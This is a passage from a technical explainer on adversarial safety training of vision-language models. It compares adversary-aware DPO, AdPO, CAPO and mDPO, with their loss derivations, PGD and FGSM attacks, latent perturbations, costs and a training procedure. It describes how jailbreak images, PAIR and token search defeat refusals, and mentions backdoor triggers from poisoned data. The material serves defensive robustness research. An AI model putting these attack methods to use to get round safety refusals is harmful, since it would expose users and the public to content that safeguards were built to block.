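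The rejected response's probability and the DPO loss can be maximised by different images. Suppose that on the clean image the refusal has a log-probability of −1 and the harmful answer −40. One perturbation raises the harmful answer to −20 and leaves the refusal unchanged. A second raises the harmful answer only to −25 but lowers the refusal to −15. An attack on the rejected response alone would select the first, but the DPO loss is higher under the second because the refusal leads by only 10 instead of 19. Raising the harmful answer's probability also doesn't necessarily lower the refusal's, since at a log-probability of −20 the harmful answer still has a probability of only about two in a billion.

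So the loss measured during training can be lower than the true worst case, even if PGD optimises its own objective perfectly. The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues describe for adversarial training therefore doesn't apply. The mismatch between the attack's objective and the training loss is greater when Weng and colleagues train the reference model, because the loss on harmful pairs then contains only the refusal, while the attack's objective contains only the harmful answer.

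It's less clear that the exact objective would make a safer model. In the example, the perturbation that lowers the refusal to −15 makes the model produce a third response. This might be a harmful answer worded differently from the recorded one, which is a real jailbreak that the narrower attack could miss, but it might also be nonsense or another refusal. If the preferred response is always "Sorry, I can't do that", an attack can raise the loss just by making the model refuse in other words, and the outer loop would then train the model on phrasing.

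Nobody seems to have tested adversarial training of vision-language models with an attack that maximises the difference in likelihood between the harmful and safe answers. Xhonneux and colleagues use almost the same loss on text-only models, with an attack that only makes the harmful answer more likely. They suggest making the safe answer less likely instead, or computing a separate perturbation for each response, but leave both to future work and note that two attacks would take more compute. Maximising the difference needs only one attack. It requires scoring one more response at each step, but a refusal of a few words adds little computation if the code processes the image and prompt only once for both responses.

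AdPO's attack uses no response at all. Liu and colleagues look for the image whose encoded features are furthest from the clean ones:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x_I\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{org}}(x_I)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. AdPO could hardly target a rejected response, because the model writes that response after the attack, by describing the perturbed image. Liu and colleagues also say that an untargeted attack needs no labels, succeeds often enough to supply rejected responses reliably, and prepares the model for a wider range of attacks.

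At the start of training the two encoders are identical, so the feature distance at the clean image is zero and so is its gradient. PGD on the feature objective therefore can't move away from the clean image, and the developer has to start it from a small random perturbation instead.

An attack on features takes little compute because its gradients never pass through the language model. It also has some appeal for safety, because the language model receives image information only through the encoder. If no perturbation within the budget could shift the features much, no image attack within that budget could do much either. But PGD searches for the largest shift, and a successful attack may need only a small one in the right direction. Liu and colleagues report failures of this kind. AdPO is most vulnerable when the attacker's target is close to the truth, as when a perturbed photograph of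 people walking down a street makes the model describe them as playing there. They attribute this to the ambiguity of such fine distinctions. Training against large feature shifts may also contribute, though they don't test that.

For refusal training, a reasonable default is to choose the perturbation that most raises the probability of the rejected response, though the difference objective is also worth trying. The feature objective is better suited to AdPO's aim of correct image understanding.

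### Perturbing activations instead of pixels

Weng and colleagues also tried placing the perturbation inside the network. They split the model into an early part $h_\theta$, which turns the image and text into hidden activations, and a later part $g_\theta$, which turns the activations into a response. The attack becomes

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \log g_\theta\big(y_l \mid h_\theta(x_I, x_T) + \delta\big)$$

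The perturbation was applied at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of the language model. The activations there cover both the image and the prompt, so a perturbation can imitate a hostile image, a hostile prompt or both, without the computationally intensive search over tokens.

This approach comes from work on text-only models, which have no pixels to change. Xhonneux and colleagues credit Casper and colleagues (2024) with latent adversarial training, in which an untargeted attack changes a model's hidden activations. In some cases, the training made models more likely to forget triggers they had learned from poisoned data. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) extended the technique to persistent harmful behaviours.

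Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed the token embeddings, at the input end of the network, and found that this protects against attacks made of real words. PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt to jailbreak another, succeeded 10% of the time on their version of Zephyr-7B and 40% of the time on a version that other researchers had trained against real adversarial text. When they fine-tuned Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, with the same preference loss but no attack, its robustness didn't improve, so the protection came from the perturbations.

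Perturbing deeper activations gave much less protection against hostile images. The table below compares Weng and colleagues' full method with two variants. The reference-only variant uses perturbations only when training the reference model, and the loss-only variant uses them only in the DPO loss. Attack success rates are for the per-request image attack. MM-Vet is a benchmark of ordinary questions about images, and higher scores are better.

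| Model | Method | Attack success, pixel | Attack success, latent | MM-Vet, pixel | MM-Vet, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | reference-only | 1.0% | 2.5% | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | loss-only | 8.5% | 31.5% | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | full method | 0.5% | 2.0% | 24.2 | 25.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | reference-only | 8.5% | 11.0% | 38.0 | 41.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | loss-only | 3.5% | 12.0% | 38.9 | 39.6 |
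| LLaVA-1.6 | full method | 0.5% | 10.5% | 37.6 | 42.6 |

(Another table in the same paper gives 0.0% for the full pixel method on LLaVA-1.6, a difference of one request.)

After plain DPO, attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeed 33.0% of the time, so the latent loss-only variant prevents only three more successes in 200. On LLaVA-1.6, plain DPO's rate is 7.0%, lower than that of every latent variant. The latent full method keeps more of that model's ordinary ability, with an MM-Vet score of 42.6 compared with 38.3 for plain DPO and 43.1 for the original model. It also stops all the composed-image attacks, which succeed 7.1% of the time after plain DPO. A developer who mainly worries about black-box images might accept that trade-off.

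The pixel versions have an advantage in this test because the attack also changes pixels. But they also do better against text jailbreaks, which should suit the latent versions more. With the full method, text jailbreaks succeed 8.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 after pixel training and 24.9% after latent training.

In their preprint, Weng and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to particular patterns in the activations and generalises poorly to natural harmful requests. In the published version, they propose that latent perturbations cover fewer of the variations that real attacks produce, and that the optimisation may be harder. They do not test any of these explanations.

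The size of the perturbation could also matter. A pixel budget can be set relative to the 255 brightness levels, but activations have no equivalent scale. Xhonneux and colleagues set the limit at 5% to 10% of the average size of the model's token embeddings, and find that larger budgets increase robustness but reduce utility. Weng and colleagues don't report their latent budget. Their LLaVA-1.6 results, with weaker protection and higher utility, are consistent with too small a budget, but this can't explain all their results. Too small a perturbation should leave the model about as vulnerable as plain DPO does, yet on LLaVA-1.5, composed images succeed 23.1% of the time after latent loss-only training and 8.8% after plain DPO.

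On this evidence, perturbing pixels is the safer choice, at least against hostile images. The comparison covers only two related models, and Weng and colleagues don't report results for each layer separately, so a better choice of layer or budget might change the result.

### One large step or several small ones

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheapest version of the attack. It computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

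$$\delta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{x_I} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_I,\; x_T)$$

followed by a clip to the valid range. In the three-pixel example, FGSM would have pushed the value that starts at 60 straight down to 56. It has no later steps in which to turn back.

Training on FGSM, a one-step attack, can produce false robustness, in which the model resists that attack but little else. FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image to predict the model's response at the edge of the perturbation budget. The outer loop can lower the loss as intended, by making the harmful answer unlikely throughout the budget. It can also lower the loss by making the model's response so nonlinear that FGSM's prediction fails.

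Suppose that the log-probability of the harmful answer depends on a single change $\delta$ as $-12 + 4\delta - \delta^2$, with a budget of 4. The slope is positive at the clean image, so FGSM jumps to $\delta = 4$, where the log-probability is still −12 and the attack appears to have failed. But at $\delta = 2$ the log-probability is −8, which makes the harmful answer about 55 times more likely than at the start. PGD with a step size of 1 reaches that point in two steps. Training only on FGSM images does not correct this weakness, which an attack with more steps would reveal but the training loss does not.

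Weng and colleagues compared the two attacks using the loss-only variant on four models. They again tested the models with the per-request attack, which should defeat a model that has learned to resist only single-step attacks.

| Model | Plain DPO | Trained with PGD | Trained with FGSM | MM-Vet, PGD | MM-Vet, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.0% | 8.5% | 4.0% | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7.0% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 38.9 | 39.4 |
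| Qwen2-VL | 6.0% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 54.1 | 61.7 |
| InternVL2 | 33.5% | 19.0% | 26.0% | 56.7 | 58.4 |

FGSM does better on LLaVA-1.5 and worse on the other three models. The attack succeeds on 8 requests against 17 on LLaVA-1.5, and on 52 against 38 on InternVL2. With 200 requests and one training run reported for each, chance could plausibly explain either gap. The results for composed images are more consistent. These images succeed more often after FGSM training on all four models, and on InternVL2 their success rate is nearly twice as high (16.9% against 8.8%).

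These results look like the effect of a weaker attack, with less safety and a little more utility. They don't show the collapse that false robustness would cause, since every FGSM-trained model resists the test attack better than plain DPO, though on Qwen2-VL only by a single request.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained text-only models with a single attack step the size of the whole perturbation budget. These models were about as robust as those trained with ten steps, with a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and utility. One-step training therefore seems good enough for trying out data and settings. PGD is the better choice for the final run, because the evidence for FGSM is mixed and its failures are hard to notice during training.

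### What the attack costs

Every PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass through the model. Weng and colleagues report these times per training iteration, in seconds:

| Model | Supervised tuning | DPO | Direct adversarial training | Adversary-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28 | 45 | 225 | 227 |
| Qwen2-VL | 31 | 84 | 360 | 396 |

Adding the attack makes DPO about five times slower on both models. On LLaVA-1.5, direct adversarial training, the baseline with no reference model, takes almost as long as adversary-aware DPO, so nearly all of the extra time is spent computing the attack. These figures exclude the separate stage that trains the reference model.

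The timings also allow a rough estimate of the missing step count. The estimate assumes that a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, which is plausible when most weights are frozen. A DPO update needs six passes: a forward and a backward pass for each of the two responses in the model being trained, and a forward pass for each in the reference model. On LLaVA-1.5, this works out to 7.5 seconds per pass. An attack step needs two passes, or 15 seconds, so the 182 seconds added by the attack are enough for about twelve steps. The same calculation for Qwen2-VL gives about eleven. These results suggest a step count near the usual ten, but they depend on details of the code, so the actual setting may differ.

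Searching over text would take far more computation than perturbing embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 forward and backward passes per attack for the leading token-search method, compared with 20 for their own. On one A100 graphics processor with Mistral-7B, a single update took 1,568 seconds with the token search and 3.2 seconds with perturbed embeddings. After adjusting for different batch sizes, the gap is about 120-fold.

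AdPO saves time in another way, by running its attack only through the encoder and training that encoder with a language model of 450 million parameters before moving it to a larger model, though Liu and colleagues publish no training times. Adversary-aware DPO can't use this shortcut because its attack depends on the probability that the target model itself gives to the harmful answer.

The extra training time hardly matters for 200 harmful pairs, but it becomes important with a larger dataset, such as the 28,000 to 39,000 pairs that would remain after filtering SPA-VL. Weng and colleagues don't define an iteration, but if it is one update on a batch of 64, one pass through those pairs would take about 28 to 38 hours for LLaVA-1.5 on their hardware, compared with roughly 5 to 8 hours for plain DPO.

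## Writing the loss and pairing responses with images

Once the inner loop has produced a perturbed version of each image, the developer must choose whether to use the original or the perturbed version for each of the four log-probabilities in the loss. These are the log-probabilities that the model in training and the reference model each assign to the preferred and rejected responses. Methods with similar formulas make this choice differently, which changes what the model learns.

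| Loss | Trained model, preferred | Trained model, rejected | Reference, preferred | Reference, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | clean | clean | clean | clean |
| Adversary-aware DPO | perturbed | perturbed | clean | clean |
| AdPO's pair loss | clean | perturbed | clean | perturbed |

Another option, which doesn't fit the table, is to compare the same response across two images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do this in *mDPO* and call it conditional preference optimisation.

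In the formulas below, $x$ is the clean image together with the typed request, and $x'$ is the perturbed image with the same request.

### Both responses on the perturbed image

Weng and colleagues use this loss for adversary-aware DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho'(y_w) - \beta \log \rho'(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho'(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

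The ratio $\rho'$ is the trained model's probability of a response given the perturbed image, divided by the reference model's probability of the same response given the clean image. The reference model receives the clean image in both the loss-only variant and the full method. In the full method, it has already learned to refuse under attack.

Each ratio now compares behaviour on two different images, so it isn't obvious that the derivation of DPO still holds. Weng and colleagues don't derive the loss. They argue that adversarial training can go with any objective, and add the perturbation to the formula. But the derivation is easy to redo. Start from an objective that rewards good responses to the perturbed image and penalises distance from the reference's behaviour on the clean one:

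$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\big[r(x',y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

For a given pair of images, the same steps as before lead to the best model and then to the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x') = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x',y)/\beta}}{Z(x,x')}, \qquad r(x',y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x,x')$$

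The unknown sum $Z(x,x')$ depends on both images but not on the response, so it is the same for $y_w$ and $y_l$. It cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, which leaves exactly the loss above.

A faint perturbation doesn't change which response is good, so $r(x',y)$ should equal $r(x,y)$. The derivation shows that, in that case, the optimal model responds to the perturbed image just as the optimal model under ordinary DPO responds to the clean one. The loss therefore trains the model under attack to match the reference model's behaviour on clean images, adjusted for reward.

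Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training is just starting, so the trained model is still a copy of its reference.

| Log-probability | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, perturbed image | −12 | −9 |
| Reference, clean image | −4 | −20 |
| Difference | −8 | +11 |

The scaled margin is $0.1 \times (-8 - 11) = -1.9$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(-1.9)$, or about 2.04. If the two models agreed, the loss would be 0.69. The size of the update also depends on the margin, because the gradient is

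$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x') - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x')\big]$$

with $m$ the scaled margin. Here $\sigma(1.9)$ is about 0.87, compared with 0.5 for a pair on which the models agree. Pairs on which the attack did the most damage therefore count for more.

$Z$ would also cancel if the reference were scored on the perturbed image, but the model would have a much worse anchor. In the example, the reference would also have log-probabilities of −12 and −9, so the loss would start at 0.69 even though the attack had just succeeded. To bring the loss down to 0.13, the refusal would have to lead the harmful answer by only 17 under attack, compared with 36 when the reference is scored on the clean image.

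Xhonneux and colleagues found that perturbing the reference model's input made training unstable in text-only models. They suspect this is because the reference model's log-probabilities for the safe answer on clean input are roughly what a developer wants.

Keeping the reference on clean images also lets the developer compute its log-probabilities once and reuse them in every epoch, because they never change. The developer can check the code by looking at the starting loss, which in the loss-only variant should be clearly above the 0.69 of plain DPO. A starting loss of 0.69 suggests that the attack isn't working or that the reference is receiving the wrong image.

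The reference contributes only one number per pair to this loss, its own lead for the preferred response (16 in the example). The logistic function is mostly what stops the model from pushing probabilities down without limit, because it flattens the loss once the margin is large. The reference would not do this by itself. The direct adversarial training that Weng and colleagues found unstable has neither a reference nor a logistic function, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two matters. The AdPO paper provides a little evidence that the reference does. Liu, Gui and colleagues tried four variants of DPO in their method, and only SimPO, which has no reference model, did relatively poorly, but SimPO also differs from DPO in other ways.

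$\beta$ affects how strongly the loss anchors the model to the reference. With $\beta = 0.01$, the margin in the example shrinks to −0.19 and the loss to 0.79, and the model would have to move ten times as far from the reference before the loss flattened. Xhonneux and colleagues found that smaller values of $\beta$ were associated with more robustness and less utility in their text-only experiments. Weng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 almost everywhere, but to 0.01 for the reference-only variant and the full method on LLaVA-1.5. On that model, the full method differs from the loss-only variant in both $\beta$ and the reference model, so $\beta$ could explain some of the gap between their results.

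The loss has no term for ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues leave out ordinary examples when they train with a similar loss, because keeping the model close to the reference should prevent it from refusing everything. However, the penalty in the derivation applies only to inputs in the training data, which here are harmful requests with perturbed images. The loss therefore does not directly limit how much the model changes on a harmless question about a photograph.

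### A different image for each response

AdPO's preferred and rejected responses are the model's descriptions of a clean image and of its perturbed copy. The loss scores each description on the image it came from:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \rho(y_l \mid x')\big), \qquad \rho(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

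In the ratio $\rho$, unlike $\rho'$, both models see the same image.

Now the two responses belong to different inputs, and each reward has its own unknown sum:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x',y_l) = \beta \log \rho(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \rho(y_l \mid x') + \beta\big[\log Z(x) - \log Z(x')\big]$$

The last term doesn't cancel, but AdPO's loss leaves it out. The loss is therefore a surrogate that resembles the likelihood of the preferences but isn't equal to it.

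Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to losses that compare one response across two images, as mDPO does, in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*. They don't discuss AdPO, but the same algebra applies to it. The general rule, given in an appendix to *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), is that the unknown term disappears when two responses share a prompt, but training has to learn it explicitly when each prompt has only one response. The second case applies to AdPO because each image comes with a single response.

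The missing term matters when a comparison spans two images, because adding a bonus to every response on one image can change which response is preferred. Ordinary DPO can ignore $Z$ because it compares responses to the same input. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in this case, adding any function of the input alone to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the best model.

For a fixed reward, the missing term doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so leaving it out changes how heavily each pair counts but not the direction in which that pair moves the model. In a simple case, every correct description has a reward of 1, every wrong one has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference describes clean images correctly 90% of the time and perturbed ones 10% of the time, the missing term is about 0.22. At a margin of zero, the surrogate then gives the pair about 12% too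 much weight. If the reference is correct on only one perturbed image in a thousand, the term grows to 0.68 and the excess to nearly 50%. These errors are tolerable for a training loss and don't cast doubt on AdPO's good results, described later, but DPO's theoretical justification doesn't carry over to AdPO.

A more serious problem arises when the attack fails. Liu, Gui and colleagues write that if the two descriptions are indistinguishable, the pair causes no update. That is true of ordinary DPO, where the two terms would be identical. In the AdPO loss as printed, the same description $y$ appears once with each image, and the gradient is

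$$-\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')\big]$$

which is zero only if the images have the same effect on the model. The update makes the description more likely on the clean image and less likely on the perturbed one. If the description is correct, the pair loss trains the model to stop giving a correct answer under attack. The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever two different descriptions open with the same words. In adversary-aware DPO, both responses see the same image, so the shared opening cancels.

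AdPO's pairing would be a poor choice for refusal training. The loss would raise the probability of a refusal on the clean image, where a safety-tuned model usually refuses already, and lower the probability of one particular harmful answer on the perturbed image. It would do nothing to make a refusal likely on the perturbed image.

### When the model learns from the text alone

A preference loss for images can fall even if the model ignores the images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model. They trained it with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with the images removed. On MMHalBench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 grades answers for quality and invented details, the model trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. They say the models learned unconditional preferences, meaning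 which kind of answer people tend to prefer for a given question, whatever the picture shows.

Their remedy is to add a loss in which the image is the only thing that differs. Let $x^-$ be the same question with a degraded image, and $\rho$ the same ratio as in AdPO's pair loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \rho(y_w \mid x^-)\big)$$

The model can only reduce this loss by making the good answer depend on the image. Redoing the derivation leaves the term $\beta[\log Z(x) - \log Z(x^-)]$, so this loss is also a surrogate.

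The full mDPO loss adds this term to ordinary DPO, along with an anchor, $-\log \sigma(\beta \log \rho(y_w \mid x))$, that penalises the model when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference. Wang, Zhou and colleagues removed each part in turn:

| Loss, on Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | Share of MMHalBench answers with hallucinations | Share of image descriptions naming absent objects |
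|---|---|---|---|
| Full mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| Without the anchor | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| Without the image comparison | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| Plain DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |

The image comparison accounts for more of the gain than the anchor does. The largest improvement was on questions that assume something false about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 with plain DPO to 4.17. On LLaVA-1.5, the overall MMHalBench score rose much less, from 2.14 to 2.39.

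The degraded image has to be fairly similar to the original. Random crops of less than 20% of the original image worked best. With unrelated images, 40.7% of descriptions mentioned objects that weren't in the image, slightly more than with no image comparison. This is presumably because the model could tell the images apart without using fine detail.

Copying this loss into safety training with the perturbed image as $x^-$ would be a mistake. If $y_w$ is a refusal, the loss would train the model to refuse less when attacked. Degraded images are useful as $x^-$ because they no longer support the answer, but a perturbed image still shows the same thing, so the correct response does not change.

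Whether unconditional preferences are a problem in refusal training depends on where the harmful content is. If it is in the typed request, a model that decides from the text alone will refuse whatever the attacker does to the pixels. Adversary-aware DPO may work partly by teaching this, since the harmful requests in Weng and colleagues' white-box tests are typed, and 40 of the 200 harmful training pairs have a blank image. Unless the model has begun to refuse too much, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the method also stops nearly all attacks that draw a jailbreak prompt in the image. Repeating the training without images, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues did, would help to settle the question, but Weng and colleagues don't report such a test.

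When the harm is in the picture, the model does have to look. "How do I make this?" calls for a recipe when the photograph shows a cake and a refusal when it shows a pipe bomb. Liu, Song and colleagues have a loss that suits such cases, though they built it to reduce hallucination. It takes two similar images, $a$ and $b$, and the right response to each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_a \mid a) - \beta \log \rho(y_b \mid a)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_b \mid b) - \beta \log \rho(y_a \mid b)\big)$$

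Each half compares two responses to the same image, so $Z$ cancels in both, and a model that ignores the picture can't reduce both halves at once. In the example, it would have to prefer the refusal when shown the bomb and the recipe when shown the cake. Liu, Song and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on five hallucination benchmarks. Their full method adds an anchor and a term that keeps the two margins similar, so the scores don't show how much the cancellation contributes. No one seems to have tried this loss on safety data. To combine it with adversarial training, a developer could perturb each image separately and score both responses on the perturbed copy.

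The anchor could also be worth borrowing. In the worked example for adversary-aware DPO, the model could reach a loss of 0.13 by lowering the harmful answer from −9 to −48 and leaving the refusal at −12, where it was about 3,000 times less likely than on the clean image. An anchor that compared the refusal under attack with the reference model's refusal on the clean image would still have a loss of 1.17, compared with 0.69 if the two were equally likely, so training would still push the refusal's probability up. This is also untested, and an anchor involves a single response, so its $Z$ doesn't cancel either.

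### Rewarding the right answer under attack

Liu, Gui and colleagues see two weaknesses in AdPO's pair loss. First, it may lead to unconditional preferences, for which they cite Wang, Zhou and colleagues. Second, it never rewards a correct answer under attack. The loss includes the probability of the good description on the clean image and that of the misleading description on the perturbed image, but not the probability of the good description on the perturbed image, $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x')$. A model can therefore satisfy the loss by replacing one wrong description with another.

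The second weakness seems more important in AdPO. Bunny could learn text-only preferences because training changed its language model. AdPO changes only the image encoder, and its prompts are generic requests to describe the picture, so there is little to learn from the text. At most, the encoder could learn to shift the features of all images to favour a certain style of description.

AdPO therefore has an added term that raises the probability of the good description on the perturbed image:

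$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{added}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\, \log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta\big(y_{w,t} \mid x',\; y_{w,<t}\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the description's token $t$ given the tokens before it. The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, keeps the weight $p_t$ constant when the gradient is computed. Without the weight, the term would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the perturbed image. The weight scales each token's contribution by the model's current confidence in it. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, the term in effect maximises the sum of the token probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms.

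The difference is largest for unlikely tokens. The table shows how strongly each version pushes up a token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability:

| Token's probability under attack | Ordinary likelihood, $1-p$ | Confidence-weighted, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Liu, Gui and colleagues adopted the weighting because recent work had found that supervised fine-tuning overfits and generalises badly. Ordinary fine-tuning trains most strongly on the tokens that the model rates least likely. The weighted version trains most strongly on tokens of intermediate probability and almost ignores those that the attack has made very unlikely. This protects the model from large changes, but the strongest attacks then produce the weakest training signal. This may be rare with a training budget of 2/255, but it could become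 a problem with a larger one.

(The paper prints two versions of the formula as though they were equal. The other one weights the whole description by its total probability. For a description of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, that weight would be about 0.0008, and the term would have almost no effect. The version by token must be the intended one.)

The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{added}}$$

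Liu, Gui and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1, which gives the two terms unequal influence. At a margin of zero, the pair loss pushes on each token's log-probability with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(0) = 0.05$, while the added term pushes with a strength of $p_t$. This difference largely fixes the problem with failed attacks. When both descriptions are the same, the pair loss pushes the correct tokens down on the perturbed image with a strength of 0.05, but the added term pushes them up more strongly as long as their probability is above 0.05.

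The weighting makes a clear difference in the paper's ablation. With it, the model scored 73.6 on clean images and 52.3 on perturbed ones. With an ordinary likelihood term in its place, the scores were 70.0 and 41.1. (These appear to be results on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, because the full method's scores match its VQAv2 scores elsewhere in the paper.)

The first version of the AdPO paper, from April 2025, used the ordinary likelihood term. Liu, Gui and colleagues reported there that raising $\lambda$ improved robustness but reduced clean performance. In the published version, which adds the weighting, clean performance hardly depends on $\lambda$, and robustness is best when $\lambda$ is about 1. They also wrote in the first version that the pair loss alone "does not significantly enhance adversarial robustness". This suggests that the preference part of AdPO mainly preserves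 performance on clean images, and that most of the robustness comes from what is essentially weighted supervised training on perturbed images.

A simpler way to reward the right answer under attack is to score both descriptions on the perturbed image, as adversary-aware DPO does with refusals and harmful answers. The good description would then appear in the preference loss itself, and $Z$ would cancel. A second pair on the clean image could protect ordinary performance. Neither group has compared the two pairings on the same task, so we don't know whether this would work better than AdPO's combination.

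### The text-only forerunner

The loss in adversary-aware DPO has a close predecessor in text-only models. Xhonneux and colleagues published it in May 2024 under the name continuous-adversarial IPO, or CAPO. They began with the losses of an earlier adversarial training method, R2D2, which raise the likelihood of a safe answer and lower that of a harmful one under attack. They noticed that this resembles DPO and added a reference model:

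$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x + \delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x + \delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

In this formula, $x$ is a text prompt and $\delta$ is a perturbation of its token embeddings. As in adversary-aware DPO, the trained model scores both responses under attack, and the reference model scores both on the clean input. Both papers also use the same preferred response, "Sorry, I can't do that".

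The squared loss comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that Xhonneux and colleagues chose because it overfits less. DPO always gives the model some reason to widen the gap between the two responses. IPO sets a target and penalises overshooting it. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target for $h$ is 5. In the worked example, $h$ is −19, so the loss is $24^2 = 576$, and it reaches zero when the refusal leads the harmful answer by 21 under attack. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of the loss. That is right for the DPO version, but with the squared loss it would train the model to move away from the target, so anyone implementing CAPO should leave it out.)

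CAPO worked well on the small models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. Their version of Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, resisted all the attacks in the main evaluation, but that evaluation covered only 40 harmful requests.

Weng and colleagues also tried an IPO version of their method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The per-request image attack succeeded 9.5% of the time after ordinary IPO and 0.5% after the adversarial version, while the MM-Vet score hardly changed (58.0 and 57.6). With DPO, the adversarial version reduced attack success from 7.5% to 1.0% but lowered the MM-Vet score from 64.2 to 56.6. The two adversarial versions have similar results on both measures, so the choice between DPO and IPO seems to matter less than whether training includes the attack.

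This history limits what counts as new in both papers. Weng and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to bring adversarial training into the safety alignment of vision-language models. CAPO handles only text, so it doesn't contradict that claim. But the form of the loss was already known. Weng and colleagues' contribution was to apply it to pixels, combine it with an adversarially trained reference model and test it against hostile images.

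In the AdPO paper, Liu, Gui and colleagues make the broader claim that their work is, to their knowledge, the first attempt to use preference optimisation for adversarial training. CAPO had done this almost a year before AdPO's first version, and the preprint of Weng and colleagues also came out about two months before it. AdPO does seem to be the first to use a model's own descriptions of clean and perturbed images as preference pairs.

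According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a later text-only method called MixAT adds some attacks made of real tokens to the perturbed embeddings and takes about as long to run as CAPO. The paper also describes a 2026 theoretical analysis of why training on perturbed embeddings protects against jailbreak prompts made of ordinary words. A vision-language version of MixAT would mix optimised images with typed jailbreak prompts during training. The loss of Weng and colleagues could be used unchanged, as long as both responses are paired with the same attacked input and the reference model receives the clean one.

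## Training the reference model and then the final model

Adversary-aware DPO runs the attack in two separate stages of training. Stage one produces the reference model and uses no preference loss. It trains the model to give the preferred response under attack, mixed with ordinary instruction examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{one}} = -\log \pi(y_w \mid x') - \alpha \log \pi(y_u \mid x_u)$$

Here $x'$ is a harmful request with its perturbed image, $y_w$ is the refusal, $x_u$ is an ordinary question about an unaltered image, and $y_u$ is a good answer to it. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the ordinary examples count. Stage two trains the final model with the adversary-aware loss, using the stage-one model as a frozen reference.

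### The procedure in order

1. Start from the original vision-language model.
2. Take a batch of harmful pairs. For each one, run PGD against the current weights to find the perturbation that makes the rejected response most likely.
3. Compute the stage-one loss on the perturbed images and on some ordinary examples, and update the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with new perturbations each time, for the chosen number of epochs. Then freeze the result as the reference model.
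5. Score both responses in every harmful pair with the reference on the clean image, and store the log-probabilities.
6. Choose the starting weights for the final model, normally a copy of the reference.
7. Take a batch of harmful pairs and run PGD against the final model, leaving the reference out of the attack.
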